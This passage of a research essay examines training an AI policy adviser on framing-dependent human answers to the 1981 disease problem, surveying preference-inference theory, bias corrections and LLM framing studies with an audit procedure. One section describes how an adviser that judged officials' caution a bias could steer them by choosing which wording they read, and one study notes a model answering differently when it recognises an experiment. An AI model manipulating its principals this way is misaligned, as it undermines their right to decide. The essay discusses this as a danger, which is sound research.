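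A developer who doubts that consistent respondents represent everyone can use the range as the target. Training then penalises the model only when its predicted probability that someone chooses the sure option falls outside 22% to 72%, which corresponds to score gaps between −1.27 and 0.94. Because these limits are the gaps that the two wordings produce, a model could keep the whole framing effect without penalty, scoring the sure option high when the text mentions survivors and low when it mentions deaths. To prevent this, the developer has to add a second penalty for giving the two wordings different scores.

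The human answers don't determine where the score falls within the range, so the starting model or unrelated training data will. For the 1981 figures, the range includes zero, so either programme could score higher, and the adviser should lay out the case for each without recommending one. If between 55% and 71% of people choose the sure option, the gap lies between 0.20 and 0.90. The sure option then scores higher throughout the range, so the developer can allow a recommendation without knowing what the frame-dependent respondents prefer.

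A weakness of both kinds of target is that they convert the number of people who chose a programme into a size of reward. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, point out that the 1981 choices do not show how much anyone would lose by getting the other programme. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors would lose nothing. But a reward model may treat a gap of −0.24 as a measure of how much better the gamble is, and weigh it against other considerations, such as cost.

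Varying the number of certain survivors would give the developer a more meaningful unit. Each respondent could say, under both wordings, whether they prefer the gamble to saving 150, 175, 200, 225 or 250 people for certain. Following Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the developer would then train only on the comparisons that a respondent answered the same way both times. The prospect-theory respondent above would always prefer the gamble to saving 150 people, and would always prefer saving 225 or 250 people to the gamble. Their answers for 175 and 200 would change with the wording, so the developer would discard those comparisons.

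A reward model trained on these answers would still rank the options between 150 and 225 survivors, probably by switching from the gamble to the sure option somewhere in that range. No respondent would have endorsed that switching point. The developer would have to store the unranked range separately, so that the adviser could tell the ministry that people's answers support the sure option at 225 survivors but do not settle the choice at 200.

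## Correcting with a model of the bias

Goldin and Reck start from the people whose answers stay the same when the wording changes, and need further assumptions to say anything about everyone else. A developer who knew how wording changes answers could infer the values of frame-dependent respondents directly. They would model how a person's values turn into choices, fit the model to the answers, and work backwards from the choices to the values. The inferred values would be only as accurate as the model's distinction between what people want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

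### What behaviour leaves open

Behaviour alone cannot supply that division, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. An observer sees only the behaviour π, where

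p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is that one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the rewards are. Watching the person for longer does not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Acting on the person's behalf is also very risky, because whatever the observer does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

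Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the rewards, and they find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Applied to a respondent who takes the sure option under the saved wording and the gamble under the die wording, these are:

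- The person wants nothing and follows that rule mechanically.
- The person wants only to follow that rule and does so with perfect rationality.
- The person wants to break the rule and always does the opposite of what they want.

Each of these is barely longer than a description of the behaviour. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the rewards change sign and the planner minimises reward instead of maximising it. For example, someone who chooses to save 250 people rather than 200 may want more people to live, or may want fewer to live and always choose the option they want least.

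The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs, which seems fair. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, but they give good reasons. An accurate account of human bias needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine, and a full model would have to include that difference.

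Nobody believes the absurd explanations, and people often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. A developer could use the uncontroversial ones, such as the assumption that respondents do not want strangers to die. But several explanations would still remain in the disease problem, and reasonable people disagree about them.

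### Three explanations of the same answers

Each explanation in the table accounts for a respondent's switch from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changes from "saved" to "die". The last two columns show what an adviser should recommend if that explanation is right and the disease causes all the deaths.

| What the person values | How the person chooses | If the sure option saves 200 | If it saves 190 |
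|---|---|---|---|
| Every survivor equally | Misjudges the numbers in a way that depends on the wording | Either programme | Gamble |
| Taking the sure option when the text mentions survivors and the gamble when it mentions deaths | Rationally | Whichever fits the official's wording | Whichever fits the official's wording |
| Survivors, a guarantee that somebody lives, and not killing anyone | Rationally, but believes that the programme in the die wording kills | Sure option | Sure option |

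The third explanation works only with particular numbers. Suppose the person counts anyone surviving at all as worth 30 extra survivors, and killing anyone at all as equal to losing 90. Under the saved wording, the sure option is worth 200 + 30 = 230 and the gamble 1/3 × 630 = 210. Under the die wording, where the person thinks the programme kills people, the sure option is worth 230 − 90 = 140 and the gamble 210 − 2/3 × 90 = 150. An adviser that knows the disease causes the deaths removes the penalty for killing from both options and recommends the sure option to both officials. If a vaccine did cause the deaths, the same values would favour the gamble.

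The second explanation is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd ones, and a developer who reproduces framed answers assumes it. A preference for simplicity favours this explanation because it needs no account of reference points or mistaken beliefs.

Further experiments can narrow the choice. If people answer differently when a vaccine causes the deaths, the first explanation fails as it stands. But someone could still defend it by adding that mentioning a lethal vaccine also biases people. No survey answer could refute that, and a developer who rejects it does so because they think killing is a legitimate concern.

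Evidence about how people reach their choices can help show what they want when the choices alone don't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win and call because her hand is strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and call because he seems confident. She makes the same call either way but bases it on different information. For the disease problem, a developer could ask whether respondents pictured the programme killing people, or whether they worked out how many would die under the "saved" wording. An observer still has to know what each step in the reasoning means to the person, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a computer program with labelled variables.

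### Assuming the biases or learning them

Researchers were already modelling particular biases when this result appeared. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate rewards too much weight. Suppose someone sets out for a salad but keeps stopping at a doughnut shop on the way. If a model allows only for random mistakes, the repeated stops will look like a preference for doughnuts. If the model includes hyperbolic discounting, the same behaviour can fit someone who prefers salad but gives in to whatever is close. That reading makes the normative but widely shared assumption that people's real preference is the one they have at a distance.

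In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from data instead of listing possible biases. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner and added assumptions to deal with the ambiguity. One assumption was that the person is close to the noisy chooser that most reward models assume. Another was that the observer already knows the rewards in some tasks and can learn the planner from those. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. For the disease problem, the known rewards could come from questions with a right answer, such as the choice between saving 190 people and saving exactly a third of the 600. The developer would then have to assume that people make the same mistakes when no answer is clearly right.

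In 2021, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in simulations that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour altogether. But a correctly modelled bias could reveal more about what a person wants than perfect rationality would. Noise, for example, can reveal the strength of a preference. Someone who always picks the better option reveals only which one it is, while someone who picks it 72% of the time also reveals roughly how much better it is, provided that the observer knows how noisy they are. Researchers can check whether their model is correct in a simulation because they know the true values and the true bias, but a developer with survey answers about 600 lives can't make that check.

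Work since 2025 has extended these models. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds a model of attention, which can help distinguish overlooking something from not caring about it. A respondent who reads "200 people will be saved" and never thinks of the other 400 may simply have overlooked them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) discusses a method that infers a person's mistaken beliefs along with their rewards, which would suit a respondent who wrongly believes that the programme kills people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods assume people behave in a fixed way, and studies how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning. Respondents who revise their answers after seeing both wordings are arguably learning in this sense.

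These models still need an assumption from outside the data. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone can identify a user's bias from behaviour at all, and this question comes before any choice of model. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an observer can recover rewards exactly if they know some policy whose expected reward is zero. A developer could stipulate that tossing a fair coin between the two programmes has zero expected reward. The gap of −0.12 in the pooled answers would then split into −0.06 for the sure option and 0.06 for the gamble. But this fixes only the level of the scores, and the gap may still come from the wording.

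### Letting a language model judge the bias

Horter and colleagues avoid modelling the whole decision. Their language-model judge gives each chosen answer a probability D of reflecting a bias, which sets β for that comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β drops to a half, and k controls how sharply it drops. To test the method, they took questions with known answers, paired each right answer with a biased one, and marked the biased answer as preferred in three out of four pairs. A model trained on these labels with a fixed β gave the right answer about 1.7% of the time. With the adjusted β it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model before this training. The method can recover right answers even when most labels are wrong.

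The correction works only where the judge can recognise the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, results improved by over 80 percentage points. For the four where it was close to guessing, they improved by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge had the direction backwards, and reversed its verdicts there. They also chose k and θ by checking against known answers.

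The disease problem has no known correct answer, so the developer has to tell the judge which answers to suspect. Suppose the 1981 answers are mixed equally, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, and the judge gives suspect answers a D of 0.8 and all others 0.2, so that β is 0.05 for suspect answers and 0.95 for the others. If the suspect answers are gambles under the die wording, the sure option ends up 1.2 above the gamble. If they are sure choices under the saved wording, it ends up 1.5 below. Psychologists would recognise either pattern as the framing effect, so the data support both instructions equally well.

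Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism. They reply that they do so only where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for errors in judging probability, but in the disease problem the dispute is over whether the experiments show irrationality at all.

### A correction from health economics

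Health economists have the most developed method of this kind. To decide which treatments are worth their cost, they need to know how bad people think various illnesses are. In a standard gamble, people choose between living with an illness and a treatment that either restores full health or kills them at once. If someone will accept up to a 10% risk of death to cure moderate back pain, life with that pain has a value of 0.9 under expected utility theory, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. But other questions that should give the same value under this theory give different ones.

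Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose interpreting people's answers with prospect theory and making the recommendation with expected utility theory. Loss aversion and probability weighting help explain how people answered, so the economist uses them to work out the underlying utilities, then leaves them out when calculating the best decision. In an experiment, this removed the discrepancy between answers to two kinds of question. They recommend the method for cases where an adviser cannot resolve inconsistencies by talking with people, and most developers with a large dataset are in that position too.

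For the standard gamble, the calculation is short. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, take life with the illness as the reference point, so that full health is a gain and death is a loss. If p is the chance of full health at which the person finds both options equally good, the value of life with the illness is

w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

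where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights people give to the chances of gains and losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 90% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.71 and a 10% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.17. The value of life with back pain is then 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17), or about 0.65 instead of 0.9. The person's reluctance to risk death had made the back pain look milder than they really considered it.

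A difference of this size affects which treatments look worth paying for. In *The Corrective Approach*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) describe a treatment that costs €20,000 a year for 30 years and restores full health to people with moderate problems in walking and some pain. Without correction, a year of full health gained this way costs about €51,000 or €68,000, depending on how the economist asked the question. With correction, it costs about €36,000 or €37,000. Lipman and colleagues warn that this agreement may not mean the correction worked, because it may simply push all values towards the middle of the scale, where they would agree whatever people thought. By 2019, no country had adopted the method in its official guidelines.

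### What the correction does to the disease problem

The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a general version of the method in *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023). The analyst fits prospect theory to a person's choices, discards loss aversion and probability weighting, and keeps the "basic utility" that the person attaches to gains and losses. This correction does not remove the reversal in the disease problem, because it treats the curvature of utility around a movable reference point as part of what the person values.

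Somebody has to fix the reference point before the model can give a single recommendation. Suppose the analyst measures gains and losses from some expected number of survivors, using the exponent of 0.88. The sure option has the higher basic utility if that number is below about 225, and the gamble does if it is above. A ministry that had told the public to expect 200 survivors would get a different recommendation from one that had said 300, although the programmes and the value function are the same.

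Prospect theory does not specify where the reference point should be. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) regard this as a defect and compare rules that derive the reference point from the probabilities and outcomes alone. Any such rule gives the same point under both wordings if it treats outcomes as numbers of survivors. One possible rule sets the point at the average result, which is 200 survivors for either programme, and this choice favours the sure option. But a rule that ignores the wording cannot explain why respondents switched, so the developer would be using one reference point to interpret the answers and another to make the recommendation.

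In 2007, Bleichrodt and colleagues used a different formula, which removes the reversal. They attach utility to final outcomes, such as years of life in a given state of health, and the reference point determines only which differences in utility count as losses. For the disease problem, let u be the value of 200 survivors when 600 survivors are worth 1 and none are worth 0. With the 1992 probability weights, the gamble is worth about 0.34 under the saved wording. Under the die wording, the 2/3 chance that everyone dies has a weight of 0.56, so the gamble is worth 0.44. People who choose the sure option under the saved wording and the gamble under the die wording must therefore have a u between 0.34 and 0.44. Without probability weighting, the gamble is worth 1/3 under both wordings, so the corrected recommendation for all of them is the sure option.

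| Version of the correction | Saved wording | Die wording |
|---|---|---|
| Utility curves around the reference point that the wording suggests | Sure option | Gamble |
| Utility curves around 200 survivors | Sure option | Sure option |
| Utility curves around 300 survivors | Gamble | Gamble |
| Utility depends only on the number of survivors, with u between 0.34 and 0.44 | Sure option | Sure option |
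| Every survivor counts equally | Either | Either |

The fourth version gives a definite answer, but sometimes by a tiny margin. At the lower end of the range, u is 0.336 and the gamble is worth 0.333. The weights are also medians from a small study of money gambles, and if the weight on the chance of saving everyone were slightly lower, the gamble would be the corrected choice for some of the people who switch.

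The shape of the curve may not carry over from money either. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) measured how people value years of life and found that utility was almost linear for gains and concave for losses, so each further year lost hurt more than the one before. This is the opposite of diminishing sensitivity to losses. If people valued strangers' lives this way, the two programmes would have nearly equal basic utility under the saved wording, and the sure option would have more under the die wording. Basic utility could then not explain why most people chose the gamble under the die wording in 1981. A developer would have to measure the curve for numbers of lives rather than assume the exponent of 0.88.

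Even discarding loss aversion is debatable. Lipman and colleagues suggest removing it when measuring how people value health states, then letting policymakers add back a "loss aversion premium" if they think preventing a loss matters more than providing an equal gain. Economists already treat time similarly, leaving individual impatience out of the measurements and applying a discount rate that society has chosen. Adding the premium separately makes the value judgment explicit. In the disease problem, the premium would make no difference because it would cancel out, as loss aversion does.

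### Values and attitudes to risk

Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that expected utility theory is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people accurately, but still rejects the correction. Its defenders say that it respects people's ends and improves only their means. She doubts that the fitted utility measures those ends. Some people care about features of a gamble itself, such as the chance of losing nothing. An official might likewise think it wrong to gamble with lives, whatever the odds. That official could make exactly the same choices as someone who cares only about outcomes, so the same model would fit both, but the correction would discard something the official cares about.

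Thoma's main example is the Cookie Monster, who wants each cookie as much as the last. He prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 0 or 100. Expected utility theory can represent this choice only with a curve in which later cookies add less utility, even though he values them all equally. The curve therefore reflects his caution as well as his desire for cookies, and the basic utility in prospect theory could mix the two in the same way. Some studies have found that this basic utility agrees with people's direct judgments of how much they value outcomes, which supports the correction. But those studies covered a narrow range of gambles, and the one Thoma discusses in detail involved only gains of money.

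She then objects that even if the fitted utility measures people's ends, the correction still imposes a particular attitude to risk. The Cookie Monster has a cousin who also values all cookies equally but prefers the gamble to a guaranteed 47 cookies. Thoma considers both rational. Maximising the expected value of their shared utility would force the cousin's choice on the Cookie Monster, even though his own choice was not a mistake.

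The choice about the 600 people illustrates this objection. If a respondent values every survivor equally, the corrected adviser has no reason to prefer either programme, since both save 200 people on average. If the sure option saved only 190, the adviser would recommend the gamble. But a respondent might still want to save 190 people for certain because they think it reckless to risk losing everyone, and the correction would remove that caution as a bias. Expected utility theory does not require removing it, because the theory allows people to be cautious as long as they are consistent.

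Thoma proposes instead to find the consistent set of preferences that most closely fits the person's actual choices. This keeps their caution but does not settle the disease problem. The prospect-theory respondent in the earlier calculation took the sure option from 173 survivors upwards under the saved wording and from 222 upwards under the die wording. Suppose this person answers for every whole number of survivors under both wordings. A consistent model that switches to the sure option at 190 contradicts 17 answers under the saved wording and 32 under the die wording, 49 in total. A model that switches at 210 contradicts 37 and 12, also 49 in total. Every switching point from 173 to 222 fits equally well, so the closest fit leaves the original question undecided unless the developer also considers how large each mismatch is.

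Thoma's reasons for deferring to people apply to choices about their own affairs, where overruling them can be insulting or intrusive. Respondents to the disease problem are choosing for strangers, so setting aside their attitude to risk doesn't intrude on their lives. A ministry may still want to respect the public's caution because the public should have a say in how officials take risks with lives. If so, the attitudes of the 600 people at risk might count for more than those of a survey sample.

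### Who chooses the model

Conitzer and colleagues ask whether "true" values correspond to anything real. The question is especially pressing here because a fitted model produces an estimate even when there is no true value to estimate. If a respondent with incomplete preferences switches programmes, the model will assign them a value of u between 0.34 and 0.44, as it does for everyone else who switches, and the corrected adviser will report that they prefer the sure option.

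A model also makes it easier to hide the abuse that Conitzer and colleagues warn of, correcting away inconvenient feedback. A ministry that wanted the gamble could set the reference point at 300 survivors and call it the public's reasonable expectation. It would not have to delete any answers, and few people would read the formula containing the decisive number. The developer can make such abuse harder by committing to a model before seeing which programme it favours, and by publishing the results of the other plausible models. If those results differ, as in the table above, the adviser's recommendation depends more on the choice of model than on the survey.

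Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more extreme danger. A system that believes a person pursues their own values badly can serve those values better, as it understands them, by taking decisions away from the person. An adviser that regarded officials' caution as a bias would have a reason to steer them towards the gamble, for instance by choosing which description they read. The mathematics of rewards and planners does not yet include anything like a right to make up one's own mind, so the developer would have to add one separately.

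### Choosing with limited time and attention

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour modelling people by starting from resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory. On this view, many biases are by-products of sensible shortcuts. A developer can then derive the biases from those limits instead of listing each one separately, and so has much less freedom to call any unwelcome answer a mistake.

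Suppose a respondent values every survivor equally but answers from the description given, because working out the other one takes effort. If they switch programmes at 173 and 222 as before, this shortcut loses few lives on average. At worst, they save 173 people for certain when the gamble would save 200 on average, or gamble when they could have saved 221 for certain. In the original problem the shortcut makes no difference to the expected number of survivors, since both programmes save 200 people on average. No lives depend on a survey answer either, so the respondent has little reason to make the effort.

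This account predicts that the framing effect will shrink when thinking becomes easier or more worthwhile. In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions, which save respondents the subtraction, removed more than half of the effect, though he explains this by how favourable each phrase sounds. But encouraging philosophers to take their time and consider other descriptions did not reduce the effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people switch only to save effort.

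Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that resource rationality can solve their problem. They consider it extremely difficult to apply in practice, and they object to versions that explain biases as the best response to the environment in which humans evolved, because these assume that people want roughly what evolution favoured. A developer can avoid the second objection by considering only the time and mental effort that respondents spend on answering. But the developer must still specify what respondents were trying to achieve with that limited effort. A person who wants as many survivors as possible and a person who wants to be sure of some can use the same shortcut, even though the adviser should give them different advice.

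If the account is right, the stakes of the survey matter as much as its wording. A respondent with nothing to lose can sensibly use a shortcut, but an official deciding about 600 lives should work out both descriptions instead. The developer could test this by giving some respondents a real charitable donation to allocate between a sure and a risky way of saving lives, and checking whether the wording still changes their choices.

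## Checking how the trained system responds to wording

A developer who has chosen what to train on still has to check that the adviser behaves as intended, because the adviser starts as a language model that may already respond to wording. If the goal was to reproduce people's answers, the adviser should recommend the sure option more often under the saved wording than under the die wording, and the difference should be about as large as it was among the respondents. If the developer averaged or corrected the answers, the adviser should recommend the sure option equally often under both wordings.

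### How strongly language models respond

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models four scenarios, in which 600 people, $600,000, 600 units of municipal equipment or 600 hectares of forest were at risk. Each scenario offered a sure option that saved a third of what was at risk and a gamble that saved everything or nothing. Every scenario had a gain wording and a loss wording. Before choosing, a model could open a limited number of cards with more details about the options. The gaps below come from unrounded shares.

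| Model | Sure option with no cards: gain, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84%, 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98%, 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100%, 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97%, 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

The gap shrank in every model with two cards, but Chandramouli and Gernand warn that the extra information may not be the only cause. The prompt without cards had a different format. Most of the details on the cards also count against the gamble, so they could push a model towards the sure option without making it less sensitive to wording. A model that opened both the "Benefits" and "Worst case" cards also read about what would be kept and what would be lost, whichever wording the scenario used.

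Most of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak scenario in which "400 people will die for certain". With cards, they chose the sure option there in 73% and 66% of runs, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. The models may have been responding to a familiar textbook problem or to the mention of deaths, but the experiment did not test which. A ministry deciding about an outbreak would need the outbreak result, which an average over four topics would hide.

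The researchers also gave the original scenarios and cards to 198 students at Penn State. When students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the sure option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. But the students chose how many cards to open, the gain scenarios always came first, and each topic appeared in only one wording. The difference between wordings may therefore reflect topic or fatigue, and the comparison cannot show that reading more reduces framing effects in people.

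### Whether reasoning removes the effect

All six models answered directly, without reasoning first, and stronger models have appeared since. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on gambles for money. Models trained for mathematical reasoning were largely insensitive to whether a gamble involved gains or losses, while conversational models were highly sensitive, more so than the 360 people who faced the same gambles. The study's measure counts a model as consistent if it reverses its choice when gains become losses, as someone who maximises the average payout would. The loss versions therefore appear to involve actual losses, so the result is only weak evidence of how models respond to two descriptions of the same outcome.

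*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found large framing effects in two reasoning models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking. Both took far more risk in the loss version of a story about a championship game, but less risk in the loss version of one about changing careers. The effects vanished when Payne reduced the problems to mathematics. However, the game is tied in the gain version, while the team trails by 15 points in the loss version. A trailing coach has a good reason to take risks, so the models may have been responding to the facts rather than the wording.

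*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test, using 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each scenario stated the same probability either as a chance of success or as a chance of not succeeding, and seven models could answer yes, no or uncertain. The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases overall and in 33.4% for GPT-5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models in the money experiment, the figure was 32.6%, though it fell to 14.1% in a smaller test with conversational prompts. Reasoning may help, but developers cannot assume that it keeps a model's advice the same when the wording changes.

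Only 0.6% of cases switched between yes and no. Almost all the other changes moved into or out of "uncertain", so an audit that checks only for opposite recommendations would miss them. These changes still matter to the ministry, because one official might hear that the evidence is unclear and another that the programme is a bad idea.

Zhang and colleagues reduced how often answers changed from 34.2% to 6.7% by stating both probabilities in a common form. The rate could hardly go lower, since repeating an identical question changed the answer 7.1% of the time. Much of the improvement follows directly from the method, because two questions that contain the same statement differ little in wording. The card experiment kept the original wording, and GPT-4.1 still gambled in 27% of the outbreak runs worded as deaths. Rewriting officials' questions could protect them from the effects of their own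 wording, though the common form may not be neutral either. Zhang and colleagues also caution that consistent advice can still be bad.

### When a corrected reward leaves the effect in place

A framing effect in the starting model can survive training even if the reward contains none. Suppose a developer turns Llama 4 Maverick into the ministry's adviser, and the reward model gives each programme the same score under both wordings. The model starts out choosing the sure option 84% of the time under one wording and 5% under the other. Take the score gap of −0.24 estimated from the consistent respondents in 1981, with the penalty strength of 0.1 used earlier. Training multiplies the odds of the sure option by exp(−2.4) ≈ 0.09 under each wording, which gives

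gain wording: 0.84/0.16 × 0.09 ≈ 0.48, or 32%

loss wording: 0.05/0.95 × 0.09 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

The adviser still recommends the sure option far more often under the gain wording. If the gap were 0.64, as in the later experiment, the two rates would be nearly 100% and 97%. As with the earlier pooled scores, the starting model matters most when the two programmes nearly tie.

The developer should give both wordings of each question to the starting model, the reward model and the finished adviser. If the reward model scores both wordings alike but the adviser treats them differently, correcting the human answers further will not solve the problem.

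### Flip rates and the paraphrase baseline

A changed answer is evidence of a framing effect only if reframing changes answers more often than rewording in general does. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with 24,070 base scenarios, of which 453 concern medical triage and the rest concern moral dilemmas, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Each scenario has two options, and the flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's choice changes after reframing. The paper reports an average flip rate of 28.6%, which is also its overall figure for Llama 3.1 8B. The other two models it studied in detail, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, flipped in 21.9% and 32.3% of cases.

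Three kinds of reframing were used, each designed to favour the option the model had originally rejected. The table gives the range of average flip rates across the three models, next to the rates for plain paraphrases.

| Change to the text | Flips after reframing | Flips after a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasise values that favour the rejected option | 36% to 47% | 18% to 22% |
| Make the rejected option's consequences sound immediate and the other's distant | 23% to 38% | 16% to 23% |
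| Describe the rejected option more vividly | 9% to 17% | 11% to 19% |

Emphasising values caused about twice as many flips as paraphrasing did, but vivid description caused no more than paraphrasing. Without the paraphrase baseline, the flips from vivid description would have looked like a framing effect.

These changes preserve the original meaning less closely than the change from "200 saved" to "400 die". In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a reader could reasonably take for a different post. Whether a programme helps people this week or in several years would also matter to an official. Some of the flips may therefore be reasonable responses to what the new wording implies.

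Hwang and colleagues found that an instruction to evaluate the options objectively raised the overall flip rate to between 51% and 53% in all three models. Asking for reasoning before the answer also raised it. A model that chose at random between two options would flip half of the time, so the instruction may have made the answers erratic rather than more sensitive to framing. Zhang and colleagues found that a prompt telling models to work out both probabilities reduced changed recommendations from 34.2% to 22.8%. Developers therefore have to measure what such a prompt does instead of assuming that it helps.

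Hwang and colleagues' own method, VALIGN, adjusts both a model's prompt and its internal representation of the text. They ask the model what values it bases its decisions on and extract a direction from its internal state as it responds. When the model later makes a decision, they add this direction to its representation, then remove the four directions along which changes in time and vividness had shifted the representation most. They also prompt the model to set aside how the decision is presented and rely on its core values. Overall flip rates fell to 13.2% for Llama, 18.2% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen.

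VALIGN ties decisions to the values the model itself reports, which may differ from those the developer learned from respondents. Removing a direction may also discard useful information. If the same direction represents real urgency, the adviser's recommendations could stop reflecting that one programme would work sooner.

### A vote on the chooser's own survival

Wang and Zhang (2026), *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a much larger shift when testing 82 models from 11 families. The models chose option B in 4.3% of answers under one wording and 68.8% under the other. This is strong evidence that wording can dominate a model's choice, but the scenario has little in common with the disease problem. Every living human votes for A or B. Those who choose A survive, while those who choose B die if too few others choose it. The model answers as one of the voters,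 so its own imagined survival is at stake, whereas in the disease problem it chooses between a certain and a risky way of saving other people.

The two texts also leave out different things. Only the first states that anyone who chooses A will survive, and only the second states that a majority for B would save everyone. Readers of the second have to work out for themselves that A is always safe. Wang and Zhang show that the outcomes match, but the omissions could explain part of the shift, as they do in the standard disease problem. The study also used only one text for each wording, so it has no paraphrase baseline.

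The effect varied widely between model families. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%. When models produced visible reasoning, the share of B choices rose from 0.3% to 25.4%, compared with a rise from 5.4% to 81.1% when they did not. Wang and Zhang did not assign reasoning at random, so other differences between the models may account for this gap.

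### An audit for the adviser

A developer can combine the useful parts of these studies into one procedure:

1. Ask about both programmes in the saved and the die wording, describing the options completely and starting a new conversation each time. Let the adviser say that it is uncertain or that either programme is acceptable.
2. Swap the labels and the order of the programmes. An adviser that always answers "A" would look perfectly stable if A were always the sure option.
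3. Repeat some questions word for word, and ask others in plain paraphrases that keep the saved or the die wording. These changes provide the noise baseline.
4. Write new problems with the same structure, such as a flood that threatens 900 people, and compare the answers with those to the famous problem.
5. Add control pairs in which the facts differ and the advice should change.

Testing several versions of a text can reveal variation that repeating one version hundreds of times would miss. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, the gap without cards differed by 7 to 50 points between versions of the same scenarios, depending on the model. A system whose answers are stable under paraphrase can still have other weaknesses. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that for 37.9% of dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes but changed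 when the story was told from a different point of view.

Step 4 guards against memorised answers, but the prompt should also avoid naming the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B a textbook framing problem and an invented one. When the prompt presented an ordinary task, the model nearly always chose the sure option, and the wording shifted its choices by only 2 points. When the prompt named the experiment, the shift rose to 62 points in the textbook problem and 79 in the invented one. Recalling the textbook figures cannot explain the larger effect in the invented problem, but the model may have learned what such experiments usually find and answered accordingly. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the result is better treated as a reason for caution than as a measurement of the effect.

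Flip rates need care when an adviser's answers vary from one conversation to the next. If it recommends the sure option with probability p under the saved wording and q under the die wording, two separate answers differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

An adviser that recommends the sure option 47% of the time under both wordings will flip in about 50% of pairs, although the wording has no effect. An adviser that matches the 1981 students, recommending the sure option 72% of the time under one wording and 22% under the other, will flip in 62%. If p and q are the rates under the two wordings, subtracting the average flip rate for identical repeats leaves exactly (p − q)², which is zero for the first adviser and 62% − 37% = 25% for the second. It is simpler to report p and q and compare their difference with the differences between paraphrases.

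### Control pairs in which the facts differ

An adviser could pass every test of stability by ignoring what it reads. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about models that give the same generic answer to everything. One control is to change the number of people the sure option saves from 200 to 500. This gives anyone who wants more people to live a much stronger reason to choose the sure option, and the adviser's recommendations should reflect that.

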